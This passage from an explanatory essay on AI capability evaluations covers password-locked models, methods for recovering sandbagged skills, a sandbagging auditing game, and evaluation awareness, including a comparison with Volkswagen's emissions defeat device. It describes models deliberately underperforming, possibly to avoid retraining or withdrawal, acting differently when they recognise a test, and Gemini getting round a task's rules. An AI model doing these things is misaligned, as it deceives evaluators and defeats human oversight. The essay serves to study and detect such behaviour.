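| Explaining mistakes in code | few | well short of all |

Training on demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem recovered the model's hidden performance on the others, but training on a subject outside the locked tasks was much less effective.

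The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation Anthropic published for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

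When nobody can write a good answer but somebody can grade one, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on both coding tasks. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward. A model whose hidden skill exceeded any human expert's would pose the same difficulty, because nobody could write demonstrations and the model's visible attempts might all be poor.

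### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden skills from locked models. One was *activation steering*, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs to push its behaviour in some direction. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning both recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, where steering failed, and that only fine-tuning worked on coding tasks.

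Le and colleagues then tried another form of steering, which sets one internal quantity to the value it takes when the model is answering properly, rather than adding a push. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in all eleven of their password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's group had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. In coding, it worked on three specialised models but was unreliable on a general one, and it failed on a tougher type of control model that Hofstätter's group had also used.

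The earlier finding that steering fails was therefore partly due to the way steering was done. An elicitation method may work better in another version, so its failure on a model known to have the capability shows only that the version tested is insensitive.

But the new method has a practical weakness because it needs a few examples of the model answering properly. Le and colleagues got these from the locked models by using the password, which an evaluator faced with a suspicious model wouldn't have. Fine-tuning needs only correct answers, which can come from any source. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as still the most widely adopted approach.

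### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the people doing the elicitation know that the model is hiding something. Real evaluators don't know whether a model is hiding something, so they have to decide whether to believe a low score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

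The UK's AI Security Institute ran the game with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless given a password. The other three were honest, though two of them had distracting habits, such as switching languages mid-answer. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it couldn't train the models, and another 80 for the second, when it could.

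| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

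Prompting misled the team the most. They had expected a sandbagger's score to jump when they found the right prompt, but honest models' scores jumped too, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. *Deception probes*, which check a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, did point to Cedar, but they also gave false alarms, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

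Training was far more effective. The blue team trained a suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a task correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tasks, to above the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or Oak on the hacking challenges. When researchers trained Oak on one of these challenges after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Demonstrations from other tasks were enough for Cedar, but Oak needed one from the task being tested.

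Training still gives false alarms when it is used to catch sandbaggers. Training on one demonstration raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. The size of a rise also doesn't show how much a model was hiding. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, while training raised it about 2.7 times as much, so most of the rise from training must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

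This matters less to an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability, because they don't have to decide whether a low score was deliberate. They need only the score after training, and a model that still scores low is less worrying whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tested task to remove any sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably.

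### From the share recovered to sensitivity

Recovering a large share of the gap between a model's hidden and full performance doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, because an evaluation's result depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Suppose the danger threshold is 60%, and a model scores 30% while hiding a skill and 70% when using it. A method that recovers 80% of the gap raises the score to 62% and detects the danger, but one that recovers 70% raises it only to 58% and misses it. To estimate sensitivity, evaluators should count how many control models end up on the correct side of the threshold.

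These counts are still small. Training revealed both sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' final auditing game, but two successes out of two give a 95% lower limit of only 22% on sensitivity (the square root of 0.05). Success on all eleven of Le and colleagues' locked models would raise that limit to 76%. Under the rule that engineers use for planted cracks, demonstrating 90% sensitivity takes 29 successes out of 29. These limits also assume that the models are independent examples of the hazard, but both sandbaggers came from the same original model.

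### Volkswagen and tests that the subject can recognise

An AI model may detect from the text of a test that it is being tested, whereas charcoal heats up the same way in a testing laboratory's oven as in any other. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, testers could get a misleading answer even with the right sample size, harness and budget.

Greenblatt and colleagues compare an AI company hiding a model's capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen hiding its diesel cars' high emissions. The cars' software recognised the official laboratory test and cut emissions during it. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car,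 a BMW, stayed mostly within the limit on the road, so the equipment or the driving was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results. The results came out in May 2014, and US regulators publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed what the cars' software was doing. The researchers succeeded because they measured the same quantity in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. AI evaluators find this harder, because they can't let a model attack real companies. But they can compare its test scores on harmless skills with its work for ordinary users. If a model writes excellent networking software for customers but fails elementary networking tasks in an evaluation, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

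Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception into the software. Taylor and colleagues describe how a malicious developer could similarly train a model to sandbag, and how sandbagging could also arise by accident, when training meant to remove a dangerous skill only conceals it. They also consider whether a future model might underperform strategically, for reasons of its own.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

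*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Some kinds of sandbagging require it, but a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

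Measuring awareness also required careful elicitation. Using a fixed set of questions for every model could understate the score by as much as 0.08. The source of the real conversations also mattered, with every model judging those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models raise the question unprompted. Other researchers count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for a later experimental model. Li and colleagues, citing work from Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, give a rate of up to a third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in tests for scheming. The rate evidently depends heavily on the test. It also seems to be rising, and The Information reports that Anthropic's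 Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors. These counts are lower limits, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. According to Hobbhahn, models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers induced it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's conduct because the model mentioned being tested so often. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they appeared to be observed. It also cites a finding that awareness expressed in a model's reasoning has limited effect on its behaviour.

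Awareness can even make behaviour worse. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* examined how its Gemini model reasoned in artificial scenarios that tempted it to act unethically. Gemini acted better when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one task it had 15 attempts to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. It often looked up the answer or otherwise got round the rules, even when the instructions allowed it to give up. Google DeepMind notes that these correlations don't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour.

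All of this behavioural evidence comes from tests of how a model chooses to act. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* treats underperformance on capability tests as a separate risk, in which a model might hide a dangerous skill to avoid retraining or withdrawal. The studies above don't show this. If anything, Gemini's tendency to engage eagerly with whatever looked like a puzzle suggests that a model might try harder once it recognised a capability test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites research in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

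Evaluators have strong evidence that models can recognise tests, but much weaker evidence that this recognition lowers their capability scores. Sandbagging is a reason to check a low score, but so far poor harnesses and small budgets have measurably lowered scores far more.

### Are the control models too easy or too hard?

These control models are all artificial, so a method that recovers a skill researchers deliberately hid may fail when a model hides a skill for some other reason.

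Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why the skills hidden in their models may be too easy to recover. A real model could underperform under much more complicated conditions than the absence of a password. The researchers also trained their models to be especially good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. And they hid it by fine-tuning, whose effects are often shallow and easy to undo.

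They could test the last of these. Using small models and a toy task, they compared models locked by fine-tuning with models locked from the start of training. The second kind needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small. To address the worry about passwords, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. Their steering method recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in these models as well.

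In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li raise the possibility that fine-tuning may appear to succeed only because it erases the behaviour that researchers planted. Almost any training might then have the same effect, so the method would deserve little credit. Evaluators can check this by training the control model on something irrelevant. If its hidden skill comes back anyway, the model was too fragile to be a useful control.

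Control models may also be too hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to defeat the blue team and could prepare for the methods it expected the blue team to use. It also trained the models directly to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, where a reader might have noticed. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might give itself away. But it might also adapt to the evaluators' methods, which none of these control models does.

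Researchers know of only a few natural cases in which a model had a skill that ordinary prompting failed to bring out, so they can't settle how well control models represent real cases by comparing the two. Evaluators can instead use several control models of different types and difficulty, as laboratories do with graded antibodies. A method that can't recover a skill from an easy control is too weak to support any reassurance, but one that succeeds on every control may still fail on a model unlike any of them.

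Suppose a method recovers the capability from every control, but evaluators see a 25% chance that a dangerous model would be unlike all of them and that the method would miss it. If they initially put the chance that the model has the capability at 20%, a negative result can't lower it below about 6%. That is still a large reduction, and evaluators who had never tried the method on a control would have no grounds for claiming it.

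### Simpler checks

Training a control model takes time and skill. Evaluators can find many faults in a set-up with quicker, simpler checks, starting with reading the record of what the model did.

A transcript can reveal tool errors, timeouts and scoring mistakes, which make a failure *spurious*, meaning that it doesn't show what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues dropped a noughts-and-crosses task for two of their models because many attempts timed out. The timeouts led to very long runs, or to results that depended on the speed of the computer running the test and so did not measure the model's ability.

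Transcripts are much less reliable as evidence of intent. An automated reader in the auditing game flagged Baobab for sandbagging because it had written that 33.9 − 105.7 = 33.9 and had scored 49.9%, suspiciously close to half. Baobab was not sandbagging and had just made mistakes. The blue team also found Yew suspicious, for instance when it repeated commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of a small model that the team trusted, padded to look larger, so the team had expected too much of it. Transcripts are therefore better used to find failures caused by the set-up than to infer that a model failed on purpose.

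Evaluators can also confirm that each task is solvable with the tools the model has. Taylor and colleagues used 78 of the 100 InterCode hacking challenges because the other 22 required internet access. If they had kept all 100 without providing access, even a perfect hacker would probably have scored no more than 78%. Greenblatt and colleagues kept only coding problems that GPT-4 had solved, 3,837 in all, which guaranteed that each had a solution. That filter removes the hardest problems, which a dangerous-capability evaluation may need most. Having a person solve each task with exactly the model's tools and instructions also shows that it is solvable, without limiting the test to what an existing model can do.

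Finally, evaluators can run a stronger model in the same set-up. If it solves most of the tasks, broken tools probably don't explain the first model's failure. If it fails too, the tasks may be too hard for both models or the set-up may be defective, and the transcripts should help to show which. A weaker model's success can be just as informative. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that the blue team trusted, won or drew 97% of its noughts-and-crosses games, well ahead of some much larger models. This showed that the game was playable with the tools provided, so the way the larger models had used those tools needed checking.

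One model's success doesn't prove that the set-up suits another, since a prompt or harness that helps one model can make another perform worse. Evaluators are also often worried about the most capable model, and they have no stronger model to test the set-up with. In that case, they can give the tested model part of the solution and see whether it finishes the task. If it fails even when only an easy last step remains, they should examine the set-up before they believe the score.
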